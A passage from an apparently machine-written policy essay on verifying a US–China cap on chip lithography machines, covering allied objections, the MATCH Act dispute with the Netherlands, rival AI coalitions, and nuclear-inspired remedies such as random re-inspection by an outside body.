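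An agreement covering only the United States and China would miss much of the world's lithography capacity. The two countries together accounted for less than half of ASML's sales in 2025, and probably a smaller share of its EUV machines, since China cannot buy any.

A cap on the US and China would also push new fabs elsewhere. TSMC could build its next fab in Japan and sell the chips to American customers. Japan would gain jobs and tax revenue from staying outside the agreement, and the longer the cap lasted, the less reason Japan would have to join.

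If the two governments tried to close this gap by imposing limits on everyone, other governments could reasonably call the arrangement a cartel. Chips would become scarcer and more expensive for countries that had no part in the decision, while the US and China, the two leaders in AI, would keep most of what they had.

Allies and other countries made similar complaints about nuclear agreements. In February 1967 West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, accused the United States and the Soviet Union of "atomic complicity" because they were negotiating the NPT over their allies' heads. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with secret meetings of seven countries in London in 1975, and many developing countries saw it as a cartel. The group aimed to restrict Argentina and Brazil, among others, but both joined it in the 1990s. Letting countries join seems to have answered the complaint better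 than arguing with them.

The accusation would be less fair against a cap that applied only to the United States and China, because such a cap, unlike the NPT, would restrict the strongest countries and leave everyone else free. It would become fairer with each country that had to accept a limit it had not helped to set.

### American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, could make the supplier countries less willing to help. It would give the US government 150 days to judge whether its allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*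 (2026).

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua, as Chinese state media, has an interest in quarrels among Western countries, but the Dutch position is not in doubt. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considers the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners. *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, has announced a direct appeal to Congress.

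Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He added that the EU was ready to coordinate more closely with Washington on an equal footing. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European companies.

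The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The House had included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. IO+ also noted that the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other chip equipment.

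A ban on servicing would damage any later inspection regime. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs worldwide, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli et al., 2026). Those in China are well placed to know which immersion machines are still running and where. If they had to leave, ASML's records would gradually go out of date, and American negotiators would have less information to check a Chinese declaration against.

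ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to the Chinese technology news site 快科技 (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). The company has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but if it is right, no foreign company would have records for a larger share of China's lithography machines.

Some Americans would rather put pressure on allies than negotiate with China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They favour restricting China's access to chips, manufacturing tools and talent, with "focused pressure" on allies to help. They also argue that AI is unsuited to inspection because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a good objection to inspecting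 models, but a much weaker one to counting lithography machines, which have serial numbers and stay in one building for years.

Their policy would also be hard to combine with an inspection agreement. Washington might order ASML out of Chinese fabs in 2027, then ask for its help with a US–China inventory in 2029. The Dutch government would want to know why its largest technology company had lost so much business for a policy Washington had since abandoned, and would probably ask for a say in the agreement before handing over any records.

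### Two rival groups

Both governments have been building groups of partners on AI, but neither group could easily act as a neutral judge. Shortly before Trump met Xi in November 2026, the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) counted nine governments. The next day, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) listed ten: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

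The signatories promised to identify critical infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and to better protect AI technology that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying the Financial Times, reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did. Without the Netherlands and Germany, the group would not include the countries where ASML and Zeiss are based.

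The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that covers 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily describes the signatories as "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Japan and South Korea would find it awkward to admit Chinese inspectors to their fabs soon after promising to guard their technology against China.

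China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and places the organisation outside the UN system. The press accounts of its founding mention no inspections, and of the founders they name, only China makes immersion lithography machines.

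At the opening, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A two-country lithography agreement would be open to that criticism. The criticism would especially embarrass China, which has presented the new organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South.

### Ways to reassure outsiders

Other countries would want to know whether the two governments were reporting honestly and whether the agreement covered enough of the world's machines. No single measure would establish both.

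| Remedy | Nuclear precedent | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | IAEA inspectors watching Euratom's | Shows whether inspectors follow the rules | The observers see only the visits they join |
| Outside body that checks a sample | The IAEA's own measurements in Argentina and Brazil | Tests whether the reported results are true | It needs its own access to fabs |
| Supplier states as parties | Nuclear suppliers' conditions of sale | Covers machines in other countries | It misses machines that China builds |
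| Published findings | ABACC's annual reports | Lets anyone follow the totals over time | The two governments control what appears |

Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan would do the most to widen the agreement. They could sell machines only to buyers who accept a tag and occasional visits. Nuclear suppliers adopted a similar rule in 1992. Except for sales to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, they would supply reactors and fuel only to countries that had accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under such a rule, inspectors could visit a new ASML machine in Malaysia even if Malaysia had never signed the agreement.

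The suppliers' records would also help inspectors find hidden machines. Zeiss knows how many sets of projection optics it has delivered to ASML, so inspectors could compare that number with ASML's own list. Gilli and colleagues report that Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the equipment that applies and develops the light-sensitive coating in EUV production. A secret EUV line would need this equipment, so an order that matched no declared fab would be a warning sign.

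A group of suppliers that sets conditions for everyone else would look even more like a cartel. The nuclear suppliers strengthened that impression by exempting the nuclear-weapon states. The Netherlands and Japan could avoid that mistake by applying the same conditions to American and Chinese buyers before anyone else.

Countries that host lithography machines could admit inspectors without accepting limits themselves. The INF Treaty covered American missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. In December 1987 those five countries signed a separate agreement with the United States that let Soviet inspectors onto the bases. South Korea and Japan could sign a similar agreement covering a list of fabs that mainly supply American companies. They would probably demand more in return than the missile hosts did, because the fabs belong to private companies with secrets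 to protect, while the missiles belonged to the United States.

The United States and China are unlikely to build anything dangerous together, but each might not report the other's violations when silence suited both. Outside observers could join some inspections to guard against this. However, everyone would know to follow the rules while the observers were there, and the inspectors could avoid any machine that would reveal a violation.

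An outside body that repeated some inspections afterwards would be harder to fool. Suppose American and Chinese inspectors carry out 50 inspections a year between them, and the two governments have agreed to ignore violations in five. If the outside body repeats ten of the 50, chosen at random, it has about a 69% chance of including at least one of those five. If it draws a new sample each year and the governments keep ignoring violations in five inspections a year, the chance rises to about 97% over three years. If the governments ignored violations in only one inspection a year, the chance in any year would be 20%.

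The body should choose which inspections to repeat only after it receives the results, so that neither government knows the choice in advance. This would work better for lithography than for uranium, because a machine will usually still be in the same place a week later. To avoid the duplication that Euratom and the IAEA had to reduce in 1992, the outside inspectors could reuse the original photographs and seals, and repeat only the count and the tag readings.

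Such a body would need staff whom both governments could tolerate. Brazil is a founder of the Chinese-led AI organisation and has inspected nuclear sites jointly with Argentina for more than 30 years. Former ABACC inspectors might therefore be suitable once they had learned to recognise lithography machines.

Publishing the results would take little effort, but governments can stop at any time. In 1997 nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to publish annual figures for their civil plutonium stocks. China stopped after reporting its stocks for the end of 2016. A lithography agreement should therefore require publication. The published report could give national totals, the number of inspections and the number of unresolved irregularities, and leave out locations that chipmakers are worried about disclosing.

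Taiwan would need its own arrangement. The IAEA stopped recognising its government in 1971, but IAEA inspectors still visit its nuclear sites under older agreements, one of which includes the United States. Beijing has tolerated this for more than half a century, so it might also accept an outside body that counted TSMC's machines without treating Taiwan as a state. Taipei would almost certainly refuse Chinese inspectors, and would probably insist on receiving the findings on the same day as Washington and Beijing.
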